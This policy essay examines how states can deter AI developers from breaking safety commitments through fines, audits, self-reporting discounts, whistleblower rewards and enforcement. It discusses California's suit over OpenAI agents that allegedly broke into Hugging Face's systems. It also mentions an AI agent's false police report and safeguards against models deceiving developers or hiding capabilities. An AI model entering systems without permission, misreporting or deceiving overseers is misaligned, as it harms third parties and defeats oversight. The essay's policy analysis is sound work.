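Many of the breaches that matter for deterrence happen before the public has heard of the model, when the developer decides whether to run a test and whether to wait for the result. If the developer uses the model to speed up its own research, it benefits from the breach without releasing anything. OpenAI has promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of certain problems. This should help the company catch misbehavior by its own agents, but it will help the state detect breaches by OpenAI only if someone passes the alerts on.

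### Would outside auditors find more?

An auditor with access to training records could detect a skipped test whether or not it caused harm. Suppose outsiders now discover 10% of such breaches, audits would raise this to 50%, and the state punishes three-quarters of the breaches it learns about. These percentages are guesses, but under them the probability of sanction would rise from 7.5% to 37.5%. The fine needed to deter the example developer would fall from about $1.3 billion, which is more than the EU's maximum of $1.2 billion, to about $270 million.

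An audit would have to be thorough to reliably detect a broken commitment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the first level, which Brundage and colleagues consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and look at the organization as a whole. They could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues say that the top two levels aren't yet feasible. The researchers also want audits to cover internal use and to continue as models change, because an accurate report can be out of date within days.

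An audit in the next few years is more likely to catch carelessness than a determined effort to deceive. Audits are still valuable because a test that everyone forgot to run leaves a gap in the records, and an employee who would never volunteer information about a violation may answer truthfully when an auditor asks.

Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. If developers choose and pay the auditors, the experience of Gujarat suggests that many of the reports will be too lenient. The incentive to please clients could be even stronger in frontier AI, because an auditor with only a dozen possible clients loses a significant part of its market when it loses one. The external auditors under the White House accord already have this problem, since each company hires its own. However, some evaluation groups value their reputation more than any one contract, and developers can easily afford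 a proper audit, so cut-price work is less likely than it was in Gujarat.

The state could avoid most of the conflict of interest by copying the Gujarat experiment. It could assign the auditors, pay them from a levy on developers and have a second team check some of the work. If a dozen developers were each audited once a year, checking one audit in five would mean only two or three checks a year, and the state could probably afford to check every audit. Some checks would be easier than in Gujarat, where pollution changed from one visit to the next. A developer can store an exact copy of a model, so a second team can run the same test on it months later. It would be much harder to check an auditor's opinion that the developer had interpreted an ambiguous result reasonably.

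California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, which may help developers and the public tell qualified auditors from unqualified ones. The registry would raise detection much more if the state also checked the auditors' work and removed those who had missed or hidden a breach. Gujarat had a similar system, in which auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike them off for false reports. More than a quarter of their readings still falsely showed compliance, because the regulator seldom had the evidence to strike anyone off.

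Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer, could observe more than annual auditors can. They could watch a model during training, attend the meetings where managers decide whether to delay a launch, and notice when someone switches off a monitoring system. At OpenAI they might have seen the warning signs in May or June. But they would have faced the same volume of data as the employees, so a handful of evaluators might have missed the signs too.

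Evaluators' closeness to the company is also a risk. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An evaluator who eats lunch with the engineers every day may start to share their confidence in the model. If the company invited her, she also knows that it can withdraw the invitation. Regular rotation would help with the first problem. The second would require a law that gives evaluators a right to report breaches directly to the regulator and stops developers from removing anyone who uses it.

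## Reduced penalties for self-reporting and rewards for whistleblowers

A developer that finds its own breach has good reason to keep quiet. Suppose the example developer learns after a launch that its staff never ran a required test. The fine is $400 million and the probability of sanction is 25%, so the developer expects to pay $100 million if it stays silent. If it reports the breach and the state imposes the full fine, it pays $400 million.

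The state can encourage self-reporting by reducing penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. It can also make hiding a violation riskier by protecting or paying employees who report it.

### The right fine for a developer that reports itself

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out that a violator who confesses should pay the expected penalty for staying silent, or slightly less. If the example developer reported itself, its fine would be just under $100 million, say $99 million.

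A 75% discount for self-reporting leaves deterrence almost unchanged. A developer thinking of skipping the test compares its gain with the cheaper of two outcomes: reporting the breach and paying the reduced fine, or hiding it and risking the full one. If the reduced fine and the expected fine for hiding are both about $100 million, the chance to confess doesn't make the breach more attractive. The state saves money because it no longer has to investigate companies that confess. A company that dislikes risk also benefits, and might pay a little more than $100 million to avoid the uncertainty.

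A developer that gains $100 million from a breach, reports it and pays a $99 million fine still makes a profit of $1 million. The state can remove that profit by raising the fine for staying silent to $408 million, which raises the expected penalty to $102 million. A fine of $101 million for developers that report is then less than the expected penalty for silence but more than the gain from the breach.

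Reputational loss makes confession more expensive. Suppose a developer has a 25% chance of being caught, and would then face a $400 million fine and lose $100 million in reputation. Staying silent has an expected cost of 25% of $500 million, or $125 million. A public confession makes the reputational loss certain, so the fine for a developer that reports itself has to be below $25 million. If the reputational loss were $300 million, even a fine of zero would not be enough. The state might then have to keep the report confidential, at least until the developer had repaired the breach.

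A bigger difficulty is that Kaplow and Shavell assume violators already know what they did, while a developer may have to search its own records to find out. Searching creates records that prosecutors can use, and Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) point out in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that a disgruntled employee may pass on what an internal audit finds. Suppose the fine is $400 million, the state has a 5% chance of discovering an unnoticed breach, and an internal review would raise this to 25%. A developer that never looks expects to pay $20 million, while one that looks, finds the breach and reports it pays nearly $100 million.

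The state would have to cut the fine for self-reporting below $20 million to make it worthwhile for a developer to look for its own breaches. But then a developer could skip a test on purpose, gain $100 million, confess and pay less than $20 million. To prevent this, the state has to either give a larger discount for honest mistakes than for planned breaches or take back the profit separately.

### The American audit policy

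Under its Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces fines for companies that report their own violations, but they always owe what they gained by breaking the rule. The EPA waives the rest of the fine, which punishes the gravity of the violation, if a company finds the violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days and before anyone prompts it, corrects it within 60 days, cooperates, and takes steps to prevent a recurrence. If the company meets the other conditions but found the violation some other way, the EPA reduces that part by 75%. Repeated violations and those that cause or threaten serious harm don't qualify.

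*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) matched 688 facilities that reported themselves under the policy with others in the same industry that had the same recent history of inspections, violations and enforcement, for a total sample of 19,986. After reporting, the facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, than the matched facilities. Inspectors also visited them 17% less often.

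Nearly all of this came from facilities with clean records. Their accidental releases fell by 23%, while facilities with past violations showed no significant improvement. Inspectors seem to have known the difference, because they cut back visits only to facilities with clean records. In the published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that the lighter enforcement was warranted.

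The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the policy from differences between companies that use it and those that don't. A plant that has just hired a better environmental manager may both report old violations and have fewer accidents. Still, the results are reassuring for regulators who worry that companies report their own violations as a trick to avoid scrutiny. They are harder to apply to AI, where regulators are only beginning to learn which developers have good records.

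The policy did much less to uncover serious violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 cases from the policy's early years, containing about 3,400 violations, with cases the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations and only 17% of the others. One company, GTE, accounted for 511 of the 600 violations an EPA newsletter highlighted in 1998, all because it had not notified the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. The self-reported violations also carried smaller fines, even before the discount.

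The EPA's rules may explain much of this. A company that profited heavily from a violation must give up that profit if it confesses, but if it stays silent it loses the profit only if it is caught. The example developer would have to give up its $100 million gain, which is as much as it expects to pay for staying silent. Companies whose violations threatened serious harm couldn't get the discount. That left paperwork violations, which are cheap to correct and usually earn the company nothing.

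An AI regulator could avoid this result by following Kaplow and Shavell's formula more closely and giving the largest discounts for the breaches that the state is least likely to find. A developer that confesses to not publishing a transparency report should get no discount, because everyone can already see that the report is missing. If the state has a 10% chance of discovering a skipped test and the fine is $1 billion, a developer that reports itself should pay slightly less than the $100 million it could expect to pay on average if it stayed silent. The regulator should also accept reports of dangerous breaches that a developer caught before anyone was hurt, such as releasing a model without its weapons filters, because it needs those reports most.

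Critics of leniency worry that companies will take less care if they can avoid penalties by reporting their own violations. Guerrero and Innes tested this with data on American industries from 1989 to 2003, when many states passed laws to encourage environmental audits. Some laws kept audit documents out of court, and others gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they reported. By 2001, 26 states had at least one of these protections. Pollution tended to fall where the protection was limited, apparently because companies audited themselves more, but it rose where immunity was sweeping.

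Critics are right that completely forgiving developers who report their own breaches can weaken their reason to prevent them. A developer still has good reason to prevent breaches if it has to give up the profit from a breach, repair it, and lose the reduced penalty if it does the same thing again. The state can also require the developer to explain how the breach happened, which makes it harder to pass off a deliberate decision as an accident.

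### Leniency in cartel cases

Competition authorities go further with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market. The first member to confess can escape all punishment, while the others face the full fine. American officials have described this as a race. Each member worries that another will confess first, which makes the cartel harder to hold together.

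The effect of leniency is hard to measure because nobody can count the cartels that stay secret. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, addressed this problem with a model of how discoveries should change over time. If a new leniency program helps the authorities detect cartels, discoveries should jump soon after it begins. If it also deters companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall because there are fewer cartels to find. Miller studied all American cartel indictments and similar charging documents from a 20-year period that included a major expansion of leniency in 1993. After the expansion, discoveries rose and then fell, as expected if leniency improved both detection and deterrence.

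Other changes in American enforcement around the same time could explain some of this pattern. The European Commission's first leniency program, introduced in 1996, also has a weaker record. Cases from 1990 to 2003 provide no evidence that it made collusion harder, though that period ends soon after an important revision of the program in 2002.

Laboratory experiments help show why leniency might work. In *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues found that high fines deterred people strongly when the first to report a cartel got immunity, even if the authorities had no chance of discovering the cartel themselves. Participants feared that the others would report them. Without leniency, the chance of detection mattered more.

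Leniency alone probably won't have the same effect on a developer that skips a test by itself, because it has no partner who might confess first. It might work when two organizations share the secret. If an auditor knowingly approves a developer's false safety report, for example, the state could offer immunity to whichever of the two confesses first. An auditor tempted to please a client would then have to trust that client to stay silent for years. For most breaches, though, the main risk to a developer is that its own employees will report it.

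### Paying whistleblowers

The United States already rewards whistleblowers in two related fields. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the government and keep a share of what the government recovers.

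These programs pay large rewards only when the penalties are large. Ten percent of a $400 million fine is $40 million. If a researcher thinks her evidence has an even chance of leading to that fine, her expected reward is $20 million, which may outweigh the shares and the career she puts at risk. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so the same calculation gives an expected reward of $50,000, and few senior AI researchers would risk their jobs for that. A $1 million fine is also too small to qualify for a reward under the securities program. A state with low fines would need another source of money to pay larger rewards.

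*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* reports a laboratory experiment that compared leniency with rewards for reporting. Leniency deterred people from forming cartels, but it made the cartels that survived more stable. When participants could earn a reward for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level. This is encouraging, but the students in the experiment didn't risk their jobs by reporting a cartel, as real whistleblowers can.

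Whistleblower rewards could also fix the weakness in the EPA's approach. If they raised the example developer's probability of sanction from 25% to 50%, it would face an expected penalty of $200 million for staying silent. It would do better to confess and give up its $100 million gain, yet it would earn nothing by planning the breach in advance. The state could add a margin to the amount it collects in case it underestimates the gain. The developer would also have to confess quickly, because it would lose the discount once an employee reported the breach.

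Large rewards may attract weak claims. A researcher who lost an argument about how to interpret a test might report her colleagues' judgment as a violation in the hope of a payment. The state can discourage this by paying only from fines it has collected, and only for evidence it didn't already have. Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* reviews similar proposals to pay the first person who brings "hard information" about an undetected cartel. For an AI developer, hard information might be an empty test log or a message telling staff to skip the test. Investigators would still have to read the weak claims, but with only a dozen developers this shouldn't overwhelm a competent office.

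A greater risk is that informants will wait. If a law fines developers for each day of a breach and pays whistleblowers a share of the fine, an employee earns more by staying quiet for another month. The state could avoid this by calculating her reward as if the breach had ended soon after she learned of it. It could also let her report internally first without losing her priority over later informants, which would give the company a few weeks to report the breach itself and fix the problem.

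### What AI laws offer now

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. According to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a developer may not stop a covered employee from disclosing what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a danger to public health or safety. The law covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who overhears that a test never took place may have to rely on more general employment law.

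Developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these employees to raise concerns. From 2027, the Attorney General will publish an annual summary of employees' reports, with identifying details removed. Legislators could see a rise in the number of reports as a sign that something is wrong, but customers and rival developers won't learn from it which company is responsible.

SB 53 doesn't reduce penalties for developers that report themselves. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*. Skipping a test usually isn't a critical safety incident, so a developer can lawfully say nothing about it, provided it doesn't claim to have followed its framework.

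Since California's penalties depend on severity, the Attorney General could ask for less when a developer reports its own violation, and could publish a policy promising to do so. The EPA's policy is only a guideline for officials, and industry critics complain that companies can't enforce it. A promise written into the law would be more reliable. But if the maximum fine is $1 million and the probability of sanction is 25%, the expected fine is at most $250,000, and the reduced penalty would have to be lower than that to give developers a reason to confess. Neither amount is likely to affect what a large developer does.

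New York's penalty clause also bases the amount on the severity of the violation, without setting a discount for disclosure. The EU has the most to gain from such a discount, because its fines are large enough for developers to care about. Article 101 of the AI Act doesn't list self-reporting among the factors that determine a fine, although the Commission might consider it when deciding what is proportionate. A published discount would work better, since a developer has to decide whether to report a violation before it knows how the Commission will use its discretion.

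The daily fines in the federal FRONTIER Act would give developers a reason to fix a breach quickly, but a developer could save as much by fixing it without reporting it.

### Safe harbors for auditors and researchers

People outside the company can also face legal trouble for exposing a breach. An auditor who publishes an unfavorable report may fear a lawsuit from the developer, especially because auditing firms are usually much smaller than the companies they examine. A researcher who tests a model's safeguards may break the developer's terms of service and lose access to the model.

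In their proposals for AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbor, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Developers couldn't sue auditors and researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith under rules the testers have disclosed. In return, the testers would have to disclose their findings responsibly and not copy or misuse sensitive information.

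To claim the protection in a dispute, an auditor or researcher would have to show that she had met its conditions, and conduct that breaks other laws would remain illegal. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the scope of an audit. An auditor who approved a model after a careless inspection shouldn't escape responsibility merely because she acted in good faith.

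This safe harbor wouldn't reduce the fine for a developer that reports its own breach. Brundage and colleagues are generally wary of liability shields for developers, and warn against giving a company broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified people. A discount for self-reporting is easier to defend, because the state gets information about a particular breach and the developer still pays a fine.

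Developers can protect outside testers without waiting for a law by publishing permission to test their models and promising not to retaliate against anyone who follows the rules. If a large developer put that promise in its safety framework, SB 53 would require the developer to keep it.

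## From a known breach to a sanction

A developer whose breach becomes known may still never pay a fine. The state has to decide to pursue the case, prove the breach and defend the penalty on appeal. Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the probability of sanction. The table does this for the example developer, which gains $100 million by skipping a test and expects no reputational loss. The chances in the second column are invented.

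| Step | Chance of success at this step | Chance of getting this far | Fine needed if all later steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone detects the breach | 50% | 50% | $200 million |
| The state decides to act | 40% | 20% | $500 million |
| The state proves the breach | 60% | 12% | $833 million |
| The penalty survives appeal | 80% | 9.6% | $1.04 billion |

None of these chances looks very low by itself, but together they leave about nine breaches in ten unpunished. Doubling the chance at any one step halves the fine needed to deter a breach, so the state can lower the fine as much by pursuing twice as many known breaches as by detecting twice as many.

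The steps also affect one another, because prosecutors avoid cases they expect to lose. Suppose clearer wording in safety frameworks raised the chance of proving a breach from 60% to 90%, and prosecutors responded by acting on 60% of known breaches instead of 40%. The probability of a sanction would rise to about 22%, and the fine needed to deter a breach would fall to about $460 million.

An appeal can weaken a fine by delaying it, even if the fine is upheld. If the developer pays $400 million five years after the breach, and could earn 10% a year on the money until then, the fine is equivalent to only about $250 million when it decides to skip the test. Courts can add interest to offset this, but other developers still miss the warning that a prompt penalty would have given them.

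### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The possible breach was easy to detect because the accusation relied largely on what OpenAI had published, but it was hard to decide what the framework required.

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model that it rates "high" risk until it has put safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the safety report for the release, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule this out, so it announced that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

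Misalignment safeguards protect against harmful behavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do, while other safeguards stop criminals from using the model for attacks. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires misalignment safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, and that the Midas Project claimed OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

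OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had explained in its safety report that a model needs the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But the company also said it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

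Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor changed it before the release. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not be sure that the new one lacked that ability. If the rule was unclear, the group said, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's side, reports that the AI writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also found the wording unambiguous.

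The critics seem right that OpenAI was less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It applied safeguards when it couldn't rule out a dangerous cyber capability, but when it couldn't measure autonomy reliably, it relied on the tests it had and did not apply the extra safeguards. This may have been poor judgment, but the state would have to prove that OpenAI broke the framework.

Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI. But they also tend to give a defendant the benefit of the doubt when a rule carries a penalty, which would help. It is hard to say which approach a court would take to a document that a company wrote for itself and a legislature then made binding. SB 53 exempts public statements that were mistaken but reasonable and made in good faith, which might protect OpenAI's claims that it complied. The exemption doesn't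 cover a failure to follow the framework, although a court might impose a smaller fine for an honest misreading.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. This secrecy protects companies from damaging rumors, but it also limits deterrence. If the office looked into the complaint, other developers don't know whether it accepted OpenAI's reading, in which case they could rely on the same argument, or rejected it and settled for a private warning.

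The question came up again within months, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. An early public ruling on what the framework required might have prompted OpenAI to strengthen those safeguards before the attack, though nobody can know whether they would have stopped it.

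### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California acted quickly and publicly on the Hugging Face attack. It subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued on 16 November, less than four months after the company disclosed its role.

The complaint's title cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains both claims. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under it, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests models, and allowed its agents to enter other organizations' systems without permission. A public nuisance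 is something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value.

SB 53 may have been of little use to the state. The attack didn't trigger the duty to report incidents, and Constantin, relaying a report by Politico, wrote that it also fell outside the law's enforcement rules. The duty to follow a safety framework may still apply, because a developer can violate it without harming anyone. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If any of those policies belong to the Preparedness Framework, the same facts might support a claim under SB 53. The state might be able to bring that claim in the current lawsuit, since the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices.

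The older laws have advantages for a prosecutor. The Unfair Competition Law applies to misleading assurances in a blog post or an interview, so the state doesn't have to show that a promise was part of the safety framework. The state is seeking court orders, OpenAI's profits, and the return of money or property the company acquired through unfair competition, while SB 53's penalty clause allows only a fine.

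But the fines in this lawsuit are even smaller than SB 53's. According to IBTimes UK, the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At a 25% probability of sanction, it would take a $400 million penalty to deter the example developer, which equals 160,000 violations by one defendant. The complaint names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, so 80,000 violations would be enough if both had to pay for each one.

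The total therefore depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI has admitted as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be about $400,000. If it instead counted each of the roughly 700 agents that allegedly took part in the Hugging Face attack, the penalty for that attack would be $3.5 million. The penalty could easily reach hundreds of millions of dollars only if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, which the state would have to persuade it to do.

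Since a large fine is uncertain, the court orders and the loss of profits may worry OpenAI more. But both depend on the judge, and other developers can't estimate them in advance the way they can with a published maximum fine.

### OpenAI's answer and the risk of punishing disclosure

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to the Associated Press, he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognizing when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI would keep working constructively with the Attorney General.

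Pointing out that other labs have the same problem is a weak legal defense, just as a speeding driver can't escape a ticket by pointing at other fast cars. It is a stronger argument about deterrence. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state based its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including incidents that the company had begun to publish voluntarily. If the most open developer is the one that gets sued, its competitors may decide to publish less, which would make breaches harder to detect in an industry where outsiders already see little.

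The state could reply that OpenAI has not been very open. The state alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. KPBS reports that the count of more than 80 incidents is higher than the number OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. If the allegations are true, OpenAI chose which incidents the public would hear about, and the state has no reason to reward it for full disclosure. A discount for self-reporting should cover only what a developer reports promptly and completely.

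Pursuing other developers for similar conduct would also weaken the objection that OpenAI is being singled out. In the same month as the state's lawsuit, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Their case, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on the same competition law as California's and also cites incidents at other companies, such as an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want court orders, not fines, so their lawsuit can pressure a developer to change its methods but wouldn't add a financial penalty for past conduct.

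### Getting the evidence

A developer holds nearly all the evidence of its own breach, which the state first seeks by subpoena. If the company sends too little, the state can ask a court to order it to send more, but this takes time. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), California accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing its investigations.

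This may help explain why California sued before it had a full account of what happened. A lawsuit gives the state further ways to demand documents and question employees under oath. The complaint makes its factual claims on "information and belief", a standard phrase for claims a plaintiff expects to prove later. When Bonta's office announced the lawsuit, it encouraged anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

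A developer that resists a subpoena delays any penalty and might avoid it altogether if the state gives up. Legislators can reduce this advantage by penalizing obstruction separately, as the EU's AI Act does. They can also require developers to keep complete test records and allow courts to infer that any missing records would have counted against the developer. An empty test log would then help the state prove that the developer skipped the test. Otherwise, the developer could argue that it ran the test and lost the results.

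The European Commission can also impose a fine by its own decision, whereas California's Attorney General has to persuade a court before the developer owes anything. This makes a first penalty more likely in the EU, but much of the argument over proof then moves to the appeal, so the developer may not end up paying the full fine.

### Why officials act on some breaches

The Attorney General has not publicly acted on the Midas Project's complaint, which concerned a missing precaution with no known victim. The attack on Hugging Face had an identifiable victim and drew attention around the world, and the state sued within months. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but attorneys general in other states also seem most willing to act when they can point to harm. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults, according to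 the Associated Press.

Prosecutors have understandable reasons to prefer such cases. Judges grasp a break-in more easily than an argument about long-range autonomy, and victims can supply evidence that the developer doesn't control. But most broken safety commitments never cause an accident. A developer that expects the state to act only after harm will think mainly about the chance of an accident when deciding whether to skip a test. That chance may be 0.1%, far below the 25% probability of sanction in the earlier example.

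California also has a financial reason to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. This money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The lawsuit suggests that this dependence doesn't prevent the state from acting in a prominent case, but it might still discourage officials from bringing a smaller case that could prompt a company to leave.

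The state has less staff time than its large budget suggests. The complaint lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta. Eight lawyers can run a lawsuit, but in this one they may have to understand the records of hundreds of agents and examine dozens of other incidents. The company, meanwhile, can assign the engineers who built the systems to its defense. The state can hire technical experts, and a lawyer can recognize that a company ignored a warning without knowing how to train models. A dispute about whether a substitute test measures autonomy would require more expertise.

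SB 53's low ceiling makes this problem worse. Suppose eight lawyers each cost the state $200,000 a year and spend a year on a case about one skipped test. The state then spends $1.6 million to win a fine of at most $1 million. Public agencies don't exist to make a profit, and a first ruling could be valuable for clarifying the law for the whole industry, but an office with many other consumer cases may reasonably spend its time where a victory would achieve more. A higher ceiling could therefore make fines more likely as well as larger.

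### Vague promises

Safety frameworks involve technical uncertainty, and developers control their wording. For example, Google's framework commits it to new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard problems. According to Gallagher, the updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

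A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, but later said that Google had also carried out additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and the group suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. Google's records could show which model it used and what tests it ran. The meaning of "material" would still be open to dispute, although a score more than twice as high is about as strong an example as a prosecutor could get.

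Numerical limits make a promise easier to enforce, but people can still dispute when they apply. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. The release came before SB 53 took effect, but in a similar case today, the dispute would be about which models the rule covered rather than the score.

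Higher fines can distort a developer's tests of its models. A developer that rates a model above a threshold must install safeguards or risk a fine, and it can avoid both by rating the model just below. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure" under that policy to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he didn't believe it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. That pressure came mainly from the prospect of slowing down while competitors carried on. The threat of a large fine could add to it unless someone outside the company checks the ratings.

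### Promises that developers can lower

Anthropic is also the clearest example of a company changing its promise. In February 2026 it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

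There is no good evidence that penalties caused this revision. Kaplan explained it in terms of competition. Anthropic also used a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53, rather than the Responsible Scaling Policy. It published the framework shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them.

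Writing a separate document looks more like a response to the law. A cautious lawyer would advise any company to keep its ambitions out of a document that the state can enforce. Keeping the two apart isn't necessarily deceptive, and some promises are worth publishing even when a developer isn't certain it can keep them. But the promises the public reads then differ from the ones the state can enforce. A developer could still be fined for a misleading statement if it falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy.

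Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its safety framework without anyone's approval, and because it has 30 days to publish and justify the change, it can keep the change hidden until after a launch. Suppose a developer's tests on 1 March show that its framework requires biological-weapons filters for a new model. It removes the requirement on 2 March, releases the model on 3 March and publishes the new framework at the end of the month. For several weeks, outsiders would compare the release with a rule that the company no longer followed. A prosecutor could argue that the published version remained in force until the company publicly replaced it, but the law would be stronger if it stated this clearly.

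Publishing a justification has some value, because employees and journalists can compare it with the timing of a launch, but it won't cost the example developer $100 million. A waiting period would be a stronger deterrent. If a test takes a month and a weaker framework takes effect only 60 days after publication, a developer that weakens its framework to avoid the test will wait about a month longer than if it had run the test. Legislators could let improvements take effect at once, and allow the regulator to approve urgent changes when a required test turns out to be useless or dangerous.

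### Minimum standards

A waiting period wouldn't help if a developer's framework had required almost nothing from the start. The usual remedy is for the law to set minimum standards, as the federal FRONTIER Act would. Gallagher supports this and argues that auditors can achieve little without it, since a company will easily pass an audit against such weak rules.

Common standards would also reduce the competitive pressure that Kaplan described. If every developer has to run a test, running it doesn't put a developer behind rivals that obey the law. Prosecutors could also rely on a ruling against one company when they bring a case against another, whereas a ruling on the wording of OpenAI's framework may have little bearing on Google's.

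Dean Ball has defended SB 53 for not prescribing technical standards. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that people who understand it should take the lead. This is a serious objection to prescribing standards. A law that named a particular biological test might force developers to keep running it after models had become so capable that they all failed, or after researchers had found a better test. Companies might also do no more than the law required.

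Accounting offers a compromise. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit body of specialists overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, writes the rules for companies' accounts, so a company doesn't write the rules that its auditor applies. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government chooses the outcomes and licenses competing private bodies to develop the technical methods. Competition could produce better tests, but developers might choose the most lenient body, just as the plants in Gujarat had reason to prefer lenient auditors. A single standard-setter, funded by a levy that no developer can withhold, would avoid that problem but slow innovation.

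The EU has partly done this already, because a provider's duties to assess and reduce serious risks apply regardless of what its framework requires. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate under the Act, even if the company had read its own framework correctly. Developers can't rewrite this rule, but "adequate" is vague enough that lawyers can still argue about what it means.

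Minimum standards are easiest to defend when they cover conduct that will matter regardless of which tests are in use. A law could require every developer to name its tests before training ends, state which models each rule covers, keep the results and record who approved a release. It could also forbid developers from weakening a model's threshold after seeing that model's results. Technical bodies could then update the tests every few months.

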